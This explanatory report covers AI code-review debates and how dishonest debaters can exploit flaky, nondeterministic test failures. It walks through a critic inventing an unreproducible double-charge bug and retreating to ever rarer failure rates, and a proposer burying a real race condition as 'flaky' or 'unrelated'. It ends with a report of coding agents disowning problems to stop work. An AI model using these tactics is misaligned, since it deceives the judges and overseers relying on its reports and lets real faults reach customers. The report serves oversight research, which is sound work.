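# How dishonest debaters can exploit nondeterministic failures in AI code-review debates

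## What is a code-review debate, and why do intermittent failures weaken its evidence?

A code-review debate uses disagreement between AI models to check code. One model, the proposer, wrote the code or defends it. Another, the critic, checks the code and may allege faults in it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the code is correct. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not fully check alone.

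Code suits debate because anyone can run it. A critic who alleges a fault can give the judge a test, and the judge can watch it fail. But a nondeterministic failure occurs in only some runs of the same code and test, so a judge who reruns the test will often see it pass and learn little. A dishonest debater on either side can exploit this.

### Debate with a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

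Their analogy is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can let two champions play on from that position and count the score. Fully explaining why the move is good would require an enormous tree of possible replies. One game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, because either player would have left that line if a better one existed. Similarly, a critic of code does not need to go through every input. The critic picks the most damaging one, and the debate narrows to that input.

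People need such help more as models become more capable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may become unable to efficiently judge a superhuman system's actions or its justification for them. They propose giving a second, equally capable system an incentive to find the flaws.

All of this depends on the judge seeing something that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same line of research, Bowman (2023) described debaters who must back factual claims with evidence, such as code the judge can run to check its output. Bowman also wanted judges to stay at 50-50 when neither side had made a fully satisfactory case, even if one side had argued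 much better.

The proposer-critic form fits code better than a contest between two fixed answers. In the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested on 976 competitive-programming problems, the proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The critic reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees, and neither may change sides afterwards. A weaker model then rules on the solution. Nobody has to defend a position they think false, and a critic who finds nothing wrong can say so. A critic who does object can offer a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program gives the wrong output. (Debate helped the judge in only one of the three pairings of models that they tried on code.)

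Coding agents already use a closely related procedure. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer inspects the code and a critic audits the review before the main agent edits anything. In the first version, the critic once dropped a valid concern after a confident rebuttal that cited no code. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that a critic who disagrees must either cite contradicting code or mark the objection as uncited. If it is uncited, the reviewer must find code that settles the point.

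### Why a failing test nearly ends the argument

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test exposing a bug that is easy to miss. An issue in Django, a Python web framework, asked that a certain database lookup reject any value that is not true or false. A coding agent added a guard that checks whether the value is in the pair (True, False), and wrote a test for it. The patch looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. Two debaters could argue at length about whether the guard is strict enough. The project's own test, however, fails on the patch, and it fails the same way on the judge's machine as on the critic's.

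Guo and colleagues measured how much this kind of evidence helps a weak reviewer. They distinguish testimony, which is the coding agent's own text, from evidence that rests on a check the reviewing side ran. Test output that the agent pastes into its report counts as testimony. A third category, between these two, is material that someone has organised but nobody has checked. With only this material, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of defective patches but also 62% of good ones. Given the official test results, it and one other model judged all 122 patches correctly, and five of the six reviewers rejected more of the defective patches and fewer of the good ones. Even an 8-billion-parameter model went from rejecting 75% of the good patches to rejecting none, while catching 98% of the bad ones.

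These figures are an upper bound because the official tests also define the right answer in this benchmark. The experiment therefore shows only that weak reviewers can use a decisive check, not how often they will have one. When the pipeline had to write its own tests, it wrongly rejected 66% of good patches, mostly in cases where no automatic check was decisive.

In the Django case, a single run is enough for the judge because everyone who runs the test gets the same result. If results vary between runs, the test log becomes more like testimony, because the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic's report of a failure.

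### Where nondeterminism comes from

A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code, whatever the cause. The common causes are these:

- Thread schedule: concurrent threads carry out their steps in a different order from one run to the next. *FlakyGuard (2025)*, a study of automatic repair in industry, ranks this as the most common reason for flaky tests.
- Clock: two parts of a test read the time at slightly different moments and get different values.
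- Test order: one test changes a shared value that another test relies on.
- Unspecified iteration order: a program loops over a collection, such as Java's HashMap, whose order the language does not guarantee.
- Leftover state: a test leaves something behind in memory or on disk, and fails when it runs again.
- Random seeds: a seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes its later outputs, and a test that sets no seed draws new values each time.
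- Hardware: a different processor, a slow disk or a busy machine changes the result or pushes the test past a time limit.
- Network: a connection drops, or a remote service is slow or down.

*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a literature review, lists much the same causes. How common each cause is depends on the software. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, sorted 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP HANA, a commercial database. Concurrency accounted for 130, timeouts for 87, random number generation for 4 and the network for 3. The network caused a far larger share of cases in JavaScript projects, at 12.6% in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022).

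The Apache Commons Collections library, a widely used set of Java tools, had a flaky test that *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon et al., 2026) describes under its issue number, COLLECTIONS-812. The test checks that saving the library's own version of an empty settings object produces the same text as saving the standard Java one. Because the objects are empty, each save writes only a comment followed by the current date and time to the nearest second. The test saves one object, then the other, and compares the outputs. It passes if both saves happen within the same second and fails if the clock moves to the next second between them.

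The failure rate, meaning the probability p that one run fails under stated conditions, follows from the gap between the two writes. Suppose the gap is d milliseconds, with d below 1,000, and the first write lands at a random point within a second. The chance that a new second begins during the gap is then d/1,000. A gap of 5 milliseconds gives one failure in 200 runs. A busy machine that stretches the gap to 50 milliseconds gives one in 20. Two people can therefore run the same test on the same code and honestly report very different rates. (With a deliberate delay between the writes, Rafi and colleagues made it fail every time.)

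### Program, test or environment

A critic could show a judge a failing run of COLLECTIONS-812, and the failure would be real, but it would not come from a bug in the library. Both objects saved the correct data. The test wrongly required identical timestamps, and the developers fixed it by comparing only the first line and the number of lines.

A failing run also leaves open where the fault lies. If it lies in the program, the judge should reject the code. If it lies in the test, someone should repair the test, and the failure is not evidence for or against the code. The fault may also lie in the environment, which is everything outside the code that can affect a run, such as hardware, operating system, library versions, load, clock and network. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) reports 28 tests that failed when the operating system, the browser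 or the version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) changed. Such a failure normally doesn't count against the code unless the code has to work in that environment. For example, if the code fails in a browser that customers use, that is a bug.

Proposers who blame the test will often be right. When developers repaired the timing-dependent tests in the dataset of Rafi and colleagues, they changed an average of 39 lines of test code and 19 lines of the program. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) found that flakiness caused by the clock at Mozilla always lay in the test, and that developers disabled the test in 75% of those cases. But the same study found that faults in production code also cause flaky tests. Berndt and colleagues attributed 36 of 559 SAP HANA reports to defects in the tested application, 17 to the test framework and 11 to the environment. The 36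 probably undercounts program faults, because a race between threads inside the database would be classed as "concurrency" wherever the faulty lines were.

Averages like these do not settle a particular case, and the written record may not either. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of whole web applications and could explain 36 of them from the test code and the log of the automated build. Some failures were caused by a slow price feed or an unavailable website, which nobody could have seen in the test code. Reviewers also reject correct patches because of unrelated execution errors. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, one such error led a reviewer to reject four correct patches out of five.

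### The job queue

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company keeps a queue of billing jobs, and each job charges one customer once. Several workers, running as separate threads, take jobs from the queue. The proposer has written a change to the code that workers use to claim jobs. The worker first checks that the job is free and then records its own name on it.

Nearly always this works. Worker A checks the job, finds it free and writes its name. Worker B checks a moment later, sees that A has the job and moves on. But the check and the write are two steps, and a thread switch can fall between them:

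1. Worker A checks the job and finds it free.
2. The operating system pauses A and lets B run.
3. Worker B checks the same job, which still looks free, writes its name and charges the customer.
4. Worker A resumes where it stopped, writes its name over B's and charges the customer again.

Programmers call this an atomicity violation, meaning that two steps that should happen as one do not. The test for it starts two workers on a single job and counts the charges. Under ordinary load, the test fails in 1 of every 2,000 runs. The fault is in the program, and it is serious. If two workers compete for a job 100,000 times a day and the fault occurs at the same rate, the program charges about 50 customers twice each day.

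Suppose the critic reports a bug of this kind and the judge reruns the test once. If the bug is real, the test passes with probability 99.95%. If the critic made the bug up and the test has no other reason to fail, it passes with probability 100%. The judge therefore learns almost nothing from a pass, whereas in the Django case a single pass would have refuted the critic. A hundred reruns hardly help, because even with the bug present there is about a 95% chance that all of them pass.

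Citing the code, as Qiu and Gill require, helps the critic more because the gap between the check and the write is visible there. The proposer can reply that a lock elsewhere keeps two workers from ever running those lines at the same time. This is sometimes true, and a judge who sees only the changed lines cannot tell whether it is.

A false allegation is a critic's claim of an intermittent failure that the code does not have. For example, a critic might report a rare double charge in a queue that checks and writes in one indivisible step. A false dismissal is a proposer's claim that a real failure is only flakiness or environment noise, such as blaming a double charge caused by the code on an overloaded test machine.

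## Can a debater win by alleging a failure that nobody can reproduce?

A dishonest critic can win by alleging a failure that nobody can reproduce if the judge doesn't require them to say how often it happens and under what conditions. Without those details, no number of passing reruns can refute the claim. But the judge can't dismiss every failure that reruns miss, because many real failures are too rare for a judge to see.

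### The retreat

Suppose the proposer has repaired the job queue, so that a worker now checks a job and claims it in one indivisible step. The double charge can no longer happen. The critic alleges it anyway, puts the rate at 1 in 2,000 runs, and pastes in a made-up log of a failing run. The debate might then go as follows:

1. The judge reruns the test 100 times and it passes every time. The critic answers that 100 runs are far too few to catch a 1-in-2,000 failure, which is correct.
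2. The judge runs the test 6,000 times and sees no failure. The critic now says that 1 in 2,000 was a rough estimate and that 1 in 20,000 is closer.
3. The judge runs it 60,000 times. The critic objects that the judge's machine was idle, whereas the real billing system is busy.
4. The judge repeats the runs under load. The critic says that the failure appeared on a machine with more processor cores.

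An honest critic with a real bug might say every one of these things. People misjudge a failure rate after seeing only one or two failures, and load and hardware do change the rate. The pattern looks more suspicious than any single reply, because each revision changes the claim just enough that the judge's runs so far don't rule it out. But an honest critic would revise in the same direction, since clean runs are a good reason to lower the estimated rate.

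The retreat is also cheap. It costs the critic one sentence per step, while the judge's work can grow tenfold. (Rules that make the critic commit in advance can stop it, and a later section sets them out.)

### What clean runs rule out

If each run fails independently with probability p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the job queue, where p = 1/2,000, the 95% chance that 100 runs all pass despite the bug falls to 61% for 1,000 runs and 5% for 6,000. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. So the 6,000 clean runs in step 2 were fairly good evidence against what the critic had originally said. The critic escaped by changing p, and this resets the count:

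| Alleged failure rate | Chance that 6,000 runs all pass | Clean runs needed to cut that chance to 5% | Time at 2 seconds a run | Double charges at 100,000 contests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 6,000 | 3.3 hours | 50 a day |
| 1 in 20,000 | 74% | 60,000 | 33 hours | 5 a day |
| 1 in 200,000 | 97% | 600,000 | 14 days | 1 every two days |

The critic can always do this again. However many clean runs the judge has, a failure rate ten times smaller than one in that number would leave them all clean about 90% of the time. One failure would prove that the test can fail, but no finite number of passes proves that it can't. (Debate theorists worry about a related problem, obfuscated arguments, in which an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.)

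When the critic retreats to a lower rate, the alleged bug does less harm. If the company can live with one double charge every two days, the critic no longer has a case. But if the requirement is that no customer is ever charged twice, even the smallest rate is a fault, and the retreat doesn't weaken the critic's case.

A better tactic for the critic is to claim that the failure happens under different conditions. The 60,000 clean runs on an idle machine are weak evidence about a busy one unless the judge has some reason to think the two behave alike. The critic can therefore return to a claimed failure rate of 1 in 2,000 "under production load" and the full 50 victims a day.

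A judge who reasons carefully with probabilities still faces this problem. Suppose the judge starts at 50% that there is no bug, 25% that there is a bug that appears in 1 in 2,000 runs, and 25% that there is one that appears in 1 in 200,000. After 6,000 clean runs, the judge should still think a bug is 34% likely, with nearly all of that probability on the rarer bug. Another 6,000 clean runs only lower the figure to 32%. The remaining probability depends on how plausible the judge found a very rare bug to begin with, and the critic can influence that by talking.

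All these figures assume independent runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated runs on the same machines share caches, processor speeds and competing jobs. Failures can then come in clusters, with longer clean stretches between them than the formula predicts. For example, if the double charge only happens while a nightly backup slows the machine, 6,000 runs in the afternoon will all pass. The critic can therefore also reply that the runs missed the conditions that trigger the failure, and this too is sometimes true.

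### Real failures that reruns miss

The judge needs a default rule for alleged failures that nobody has reproduced. If they count in the critic's favour, the critic can defeat any correct program with a one-sentence allegation. Treating them as false would prevent this, but would also dismiss many real failures.

Kim and colleagues measured how rare such failures can be. They ran the tests of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, on ordinary computers 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 processor-years. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. A judge who reruns a test with that failure rate 100 times has about a 9% chance of seeing it fail, and 1,000 reruns raise the chance to only 59%.

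Even the person who saw the failure may be unable to reproduce it. Four of the Qiskit tests failed once in 10,000 runs, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If that is the true rate, there is a 37% chance that another 10,000 runs will all pass. The true rate could also be several times lower, since a single failure is weak evidence. Allowing for this, Kim and colleagues calculate that a tester would need about 169,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing the failure again. An honest critic in this position would look the same as the dishonest one in the job-queue debate.

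Rare failures are common in ordinary software too. Alshammari, Morris and colleagues (2021) ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each for *FlakeFlagger* and found 811 flaky tests. They estimate that 10 reruns would have exposed 26% of these, 100 reruns 45%, and 1,000 reruns 67%. These shares are, if anything, too high, because they exclude flaky tests that passed all 10,000 times.

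The excuse about another machine also has some support. Two earlier research groups had reported flaky tests in the same versions of some of these projects; the first reported 20 and the second 70. Alshammari and colleagues saw only 10 of the 20 and 28 of the 70 in their own 10,000 reruns. The second group had kept its logs, and Alshammari and colleagues used them to confirm by hand that the tests they had missed were flaky. So a critic who says "it failed on my machine" can be right even if the test passed 10,000 times on someone else's.

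The Qiskit study supports the excuse about load. Kim and colleagues at first ran more tests in parallel than Qiskit's developers normally do, and they saw less flakiness when they ran fewer. One release also had no flaky tests, although the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18. This was probably due to a difference in the code or the setup rather than chance, because a test that fails 9 times in 10,000 has only about a 1-in-8,000 chance of passing 10,000 runs in a row. Kim and colleagues warn that such a clean result doesn't prove the flakiness is gone.

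Knowing the cause of a failure makes it easier to reproduce, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can. Rafi and colleagues built their dataset from 1,745 flaky tests for which developers had already accepted a fix. They could run 1,473 of them; the rest did not compile or had no identifiable version to test. They reliably reproduced 1,052 of the failures. The other 421 tests, 29% of those that ran, would not fail reliably, even though Rafi and colleagues knew the suspected type of each one and had tools that shuffle the order of tests or the order in which a program loops over a collection. They suspect that in many of these cases, their tools never hit on the order that triggers the failure.

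These studies count failures, which are not always caused by bugs in the program. In Qiskit, about half of the flaky tests seem to have failed because tiny rounding differences exceeded a strict limit in the test. So a critic could be right that a test sometimes fails but wrong about the code. But the judge must first decide whether the failure happened, and reruns often can't settle that.

### What happens to bug reports that nobody can reproduce

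Developers who receive bug reports are in much the same position as the judge. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 reports from six projects, including the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming environment. Developers had marked 32,124 of them, or 17%, as non-reproducible at some point. They later marked only 3% of those as fixed, and about a third of the reports marked as fixed had no code patch.

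Even so, many non-reproducible reports apparently describe real bugs. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 1,643 of these reports to see what had gone wrong. In 45% of cases, the bug had apparently existed and another fix had already removed it. Another 24% came from differences between the reporter's setup and the developer's, 14% had too little information, and in 12% the two sides disagreed about what the software was supposed to do. Only 3% were clearly nondeterministic, although a rare failure described in a report with little detail could easily end up in one of the other groups.

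The share that developers eventually fix also seems to depend on how hard they try. Firefox developers marked 28% of reports as non-reproducible and later fixed 1% of those. A commercial company in the same study marked 4% as non-reproducible and later fixed 17% of those. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that the company had more at stake and so spent more effort on reproducing bugs. Firefox also automatically closed reports as non-reproducible if nobody had commented on them for a long time, and such a closure is little evidence that the bug didn't exist.

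Dismissing a report that nobody can reproduce can be a serious mistake. A man told Facebook about a security hole that let anyone post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that the report lacked enough detail to reproduce the problem, and took no action. He then exposed the hole publicly.

In *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021) found 11 reasons why bugs in 576 more recent reports from Firefox and Eclipse could not be reproduced. These included bugs that were intermittent and users mistaking a setting or a missing feature for a bug. The 13 professional developers they asked said they either close such reports or ask for more information.

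Asking for more information makes sense when the reporter is honest, but a dishonest critic can invent the details as easily as the failure. The people who filed these reports had little reason to lie, so a judge cannot use the studies to estimate how many of a debater's unreproduced allegations would be true. The studies do show that honest reports often fail to reproduce, for many different reasons.

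### How often AI critics invent bugs

AI critics can report bugs that don't exist without intending to deceive. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes training models of the GPT-4 family to criticise code. The models caught more of the bugs that had been deliberately inserted than contractors paid to review code did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. Longer critiques found more of the real bugs and contained more imaginary ones. When choosing between critiques, the researchers gave each one a bonus for every passage it flagged, and they could adjust the balance between missed and imaginary bugs by changing the size of the bonus. Contractors who worked with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

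In their setup, the raters often had a description of the real bug and marked critiques down for inventing others. A debate judge has no such description. If the critic's reward depends only on persuading the judge, the critic is penalised for inventing a bug only when the judge recognises that it is invented, and a rare intermittent failure is about the hardest kind to recognise as invented.

Later work found several causes of honest mistakes. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), 19% of models' rejections of correct functions came from misreading the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judged correct code to violate its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. Missing context is another cause. In a developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to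 Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of respondents blamed incorrect AI comments on unwritten project knowledge, and 28% on code or documents outside the change under review. In the original job queue, for example, a critic who could not see a protecting lock in another file would honestly report a double charge that can't happen.

The newest models invent far fewer bugs, at least when they can run the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, each at three levels of effort. The reviewers could read the whole repository and write their own tests. Depending on the model and effort level, they rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct patches, for a total of 27 wrong rejections in 315 reviews. But in only one of the 27 was the main complaint about a defect that does not occur, and two more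 were impossible to verify. In most of the others, the reviewer had found a real defect that the project's own official fix shares. (Language models did this classification, and no person checked it.)

The reviewers also usually backed up their claims. Of 232 rejections, 216 included a concrete input with its output, or a command the reviewer had run and its result. This is encouraging for debates about ordinary bugs, but it doesn't carry over easily to intermittent ones. Shen and colleagues only used patches that gave the same test results three times in a row, so their sample contained few if any rare failures. Nobody rewarded the reviewers for getting a patch rejected, so the study measured how often models are mistaken, not how often they would lie to win.

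Software that screens AI comments would not catch a careful lie of this kind. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a detector for review comments that don't match the code they are about. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.85 on projects at the software company Atlassian. A score of 1 would mean it caught every such comment and raised no false alarms. But a dishonest critic can cite real lines of code, describe them accurately, and lie only about what happens when they run.

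Adding more reviewers doesn't reliably help either. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used more than 80 AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All ten agents assigned to check one supposed flaw confirmed it. They believed OpenSSL responded differently to different kinds of malformed message, which would let an attacker gradually decrypt a secret. Then a fresh agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that were supposed to differ were identical, and the flaw did not exist.

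The agents also made the opposite mistake. They unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger it, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw is now on the public register of vulnerabilities. Like the dishonest critic in the retreat, this agent looked for new conditions after others had rejected the claim, but it produced a file that anyone could test.

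A short test could settle the OpenSSL case because the agents made a specific claim, that certain inputs should produce different responses. If they had instead alleged that the responses differ once in 50,000 attempts on a busy server, the same three test cases would almost certainly have produced identical responses whether or not the flaw was real.

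## Can a debater bury a real failure by calling it flaky?

A dishonest proposer can often get a real intermittent failure dismissed by blaming the test, the machine or somebody else's change. These excuses are persuasive because they are often true. They also match how many projects work, since automated test systems commonly ignore a failure once the test passes on a rerun.

### Four excuses

Take the original job queue, in which a worker checks a job and claims it in two separate steps. This time the critic is honest. It has run the test 2,000 times, and in one run the program charged the customer twice. The proposer can reply in at least four ways:

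- "The test is flaky." It passed 1,999 times on the same code, so this is true by definition. But it names no cause, and a rare bug in the program makes a test flaky just as a badly written test does.
- "The machine was overloaded." Slow machines do push tests past their time limits. The critic may well have used a busy machine on purpose, because load can make it more likely that a thread switch falls between the check and the claim.
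- "It failed before this change." Many tests have a long record of failures. If this one failed last month because of a slow database, the proposer can pass off the double charge as the same old problem.
- "It is unrelated to this change." The error message comes from the billing code, which found two charges where it expected one, and the proposer only edited the code for claiming jobs. With races between threads, the error often appears far from the lines that caused it.

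### Why a judge is inclined to believe them

Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, collected nine months of test results from Chromium, the open-source browser project maintained mainly by Google. Their data cover 10,000 consecutive builds on Linux, a build being one automated round of testing on a new version of the code. Chromium's system labelled 1,833,831 test failures as flaky and attributed 17,171 to real faults, a ratio of about 107 to 1. An average of 178 tests flaked per build, and every build had at least one. (A caption in the study gives the average as 250, but that doesn't fit a total of 183 flaky failures per build.)

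Developers who suspect that a failure is intermittent are usually right. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, looked at 52,610 builds that developers of Java projects had chosen to rerun. The outcome changed in 68% of them, although no code had changed. The change took more than one rerun in 10,406 cases, and 20 in extreme cases. Flaky tests, network trouble and problems fetching other software packages were the most common types of failure. But a changed outcome doesn't show that the code is correct, because a build with a bug that rarely causes failures will also usually pass the second time.

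A judge would be wrong to lean towards "flaky" on the Chromium totals alone, partly because a few tests fail repeatedly and inflate the count. Nearly one in ten of Chromium's flaky tests had flaked in all of the previous 35 builds. If we count tests instead of failures, 23,374 flaked at some point and 2,343 revealed a fault, a ratio of only 10 to 1.

The critic also wrote a test that makes two workers compete for one job, and it recorded two charges. Its failure is much more likely to come from the job queue than a failure picked at random from a night's 200,000 tests.

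### How to be right 99% of the time and hide most faults

Researchers have built classifiers that predict which tests are flaky, much like an automated version of the proposer's excuse. Haben and colleagues trained one on the words in tests' source code, using the first 8,000 builds, and evaluated it on failures from the last 2,000. Its flaky labels were right 99.2% of the time. But it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 failures from real faults as flaky, so a team that trusted it would have missed 76.2% of them.

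Both figures can be true because the trial contained 217,503 flaky failures and only 2,320 real ones. A program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time but hidden every fault. A proposer who always says "flaky" can therefore point to a very accurate record.

Some of the hidden faults were revealed by tests that really were flaky. In 463 of the 1,768 cases, the test had flaked during the training period, so the test was flaky even though this failure was real. Over the full nine months, 897 of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault (38%) also flaked in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real fault, every test that caught it had flaked in an earlier build, so developers who ignored all tests with a record of flaking would have had no warning.

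So even a complete record of past flaking does not settle what caused today's failure. The judge needs evidence about the particular run.

Haben and colleagues then retrained the classifier on individual failures instead of tests. This version mislabeled only 20% of the real failures as flaky, but it also mislabeled roughly 19,000 flaky failures as real, up from 2,435. Adding the length of the run and the test's recent flake rate as inputs cut that number to about 2,800, but raised the share of real failures mislabeled as flaky to 42%. Haben and colleagues considered none of these versions good enough for Chromium to use.

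### What happens when one pass cancels a failure

Chromium labels a failed test by rerunning it up to five times. If every rerun fails, the system treats the failure as a real fault and fails the build. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and the failure does not block the build.

Suppose a fault in the program makes a test fail with probability p in each run, independently. After the first failure, the chance that at least one of five reruns passes is 1 − p^5. For a fault that causes a failure 90% of the time, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%:

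| Failure rate caused by the fault | Chance of the label "flaky" with up to 5 reruns | With up to 10 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 70% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 (the job queue) | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Under this rule, a fault has to make the test fail in about 87% of runs to have an even chance of not being dismissed. A fault that makes the test fail in 70% of runs isn't rare by normal standards, but the rule dismisses it five times out of six.

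More reruns make this worse. Extra runs help reveal a failure that nobody has reproduced yet, but under Chromium's rule somebody has already seen the failure, and each extra run makes a pass that cancels it more likely. A dishonest proposer can therefore ask for more reruns and benefit from them while looking careful.

The rule also makes the opposite mistake, because the condition that caused a flaky failure can last through all the reruns. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which about half of the flaky tests in one dataset failed every time they were rerun in isolation. It also cites a study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

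Haben and colleagues treated Chromium's labels as correct, which limits what their study can show about intermittent bugs. Any browser fault that let the test pass once in five reruns is counted among the 1.8 million flaky failures, and nobody knows how many such faults there were. The 76.2% figure describes failures that persisted through every rerun, which are the easiest for a judge to confirm. The study therefore doesn't show that 99% of intermittent failures are harmless.

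In one of their examples, a Chromium test prints a page containing a very large image area, 7,326 pixels on each side, to check that the browser doesn't crash. In one build the test timed out after 31 seconds, then passed on the second attempt in 15, and the system labelled it flaky. According to the developers, the test requests a huge amount of memory from the process that handles graphics, which sometimes runs out and crashes. The problem could be that the test requests too much memory, that the machine has too little or that the browser doesn't handle the shortage. The flaky label doesn't identify which, and the build went ahead regardless.

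### "It has failed like this before"

A proposer can support the excuse by showing that the new failure looks the same as old ones that everybody agreed were flaky. Developers reason the same way when they recognise a familiar error message and dismiss the failure.

Alshammari and colleagues tested how far such resemblance can be trusted. They took 80,530 recorded flaky failures of 498 tests from 22 Java projects. To get real failures of the same tests, they inserted small faults into the programs and kept the 149,909 failures that recurred in all 20 reruns. They then compared failures by error type and stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error.

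A real failure matched an earlier flaky one in 8,587 cases, or 6%. The rate varied widely between projects, from zero in five of them to 48% in a Java library for network connections. Matching worked better where errors were specific, and badly where most failures were plain assertion errors, which only report that a result differed from what the test expected. The job queue's failure is a plain assertion error, and its message would be something like "expected 1 charge, found 2" whatever the cause.

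Even a specific error message can be misleading. An "unknown host" error usually suggests a network problem, and it appeared in over 9,000 of the flaky failures. In three projects, however, it appeared only in real failures. A judge who had learned from other projects to treat it as network noise would have been wrong every time in those three projects.

Alshammari and colleagues also tried a method that compares the words in failure logs, giving more weight to unusual ones. It mistook only 1,437 real failures, about 1%, for flaky ones and recognised nearly all of the flaky ones. This is much better than the Chromium results, but the test was easier because failures from the same tests appeared in both the training and the trial data. Haben and colleagues trained on older builds and found that mixing old and new builds greatly exaggerates performance. The inserted faults also caused failures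 every time, so this study, too, leaves out intermittent bugs.

Matching has a worse problem when the bug is intermittent, because one wrong dismissal can be used to dismiss every later failure. Suppose somebody wrongly dismisses the first double charge as flaky. Every later double charge has the same error and the same stack trace, so the proposer can truthfully say it matches a "known flaky failure".

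According to Alshammari and colleagues, Rahman and Rigby found that user crash reports for Mozilla's Firefox browser rose dramatically when developers ignored flaky test failures. We would expect this if some of those failures were real bugs. But rushed releases could also have both more ignored failures and more crashes, so the link alone doesn't prove that ignoring the failures caused the crashes.

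### "It is unrelated to this change"

The excuse that a failure is unrelated to the change can be true even when the failure isn't flaky. Another developer may have broken something, or an outside package may have changed. In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, Alencar da Costa and colleagues (2026) studied 77,354 build failures in seven open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. By searching for words such as "unrelated", they found comments in which developers seemed to call 10,316 of them (13%) unrelated to their changes. The true share is probably higher, since developers often say nothing. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 2,510 failures from the seven projects and judged 47% to be unrelated to the change under test.

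The reasons that developers gave were often thin. Huang and colleagues read the discussion of 371 failures for which they had confirmed that developers considered them unrelated:

- In 35% of cases, the developer gave no reason.
- In 20%, the developer said that the failing tests had nothing to do with the change.
- In 20%, the cause was something outside the change, such as another developer's work or an updated package.
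- In 17%, nobody could reproduce the failure.

The remaining cases involved simultaneous changes, faulty settings and problems with the test environment. Only some of these reasons are evidence about the cause. "Nobody could reproduce it" isn't, because a race condition introduced by the change would also be hard to reproduce.

We can't tell from the study how often developers are wrong when they say "unrelated". Huang and colleagues found cases in which a developer suggested that a failure was unrelated and others later confirmed that the change had caused it. They replaced these cases in their sample of 371 because they wanted to learn why failures really are unrelated.

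It is normal for colleagues who trust each other and can ask questions later to call a failure "unrelated" without explaining why. If a proposer learns how to argue from their discussions, a one-line dismissal will look like ordinary professional behaviour, and a judge who has learned from the same discussions may accept it.

### Excuses from AI coding agents

AI coding agents already make these excuses in real work. benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from benvanik's own logs, analyzes 6,852 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed the complaint as GitHub issue 42796, and TechRadar covered it in *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

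The programmer had set up a script that checked the agent's message whenever it tried to stop working. If the message contained one of more than 30 phrases, the script told the agent to carry on. Between March 8 and March 25, 2026, this happened 173 times. The largest category, with 73 cases, covered phrases that disown a problem, such as "not caused by my changes" and "existing issue". Another 14 were phrases such as "known limitation". (The listed categories add up to only 149, and the analysis doesn't explain the other 24.)

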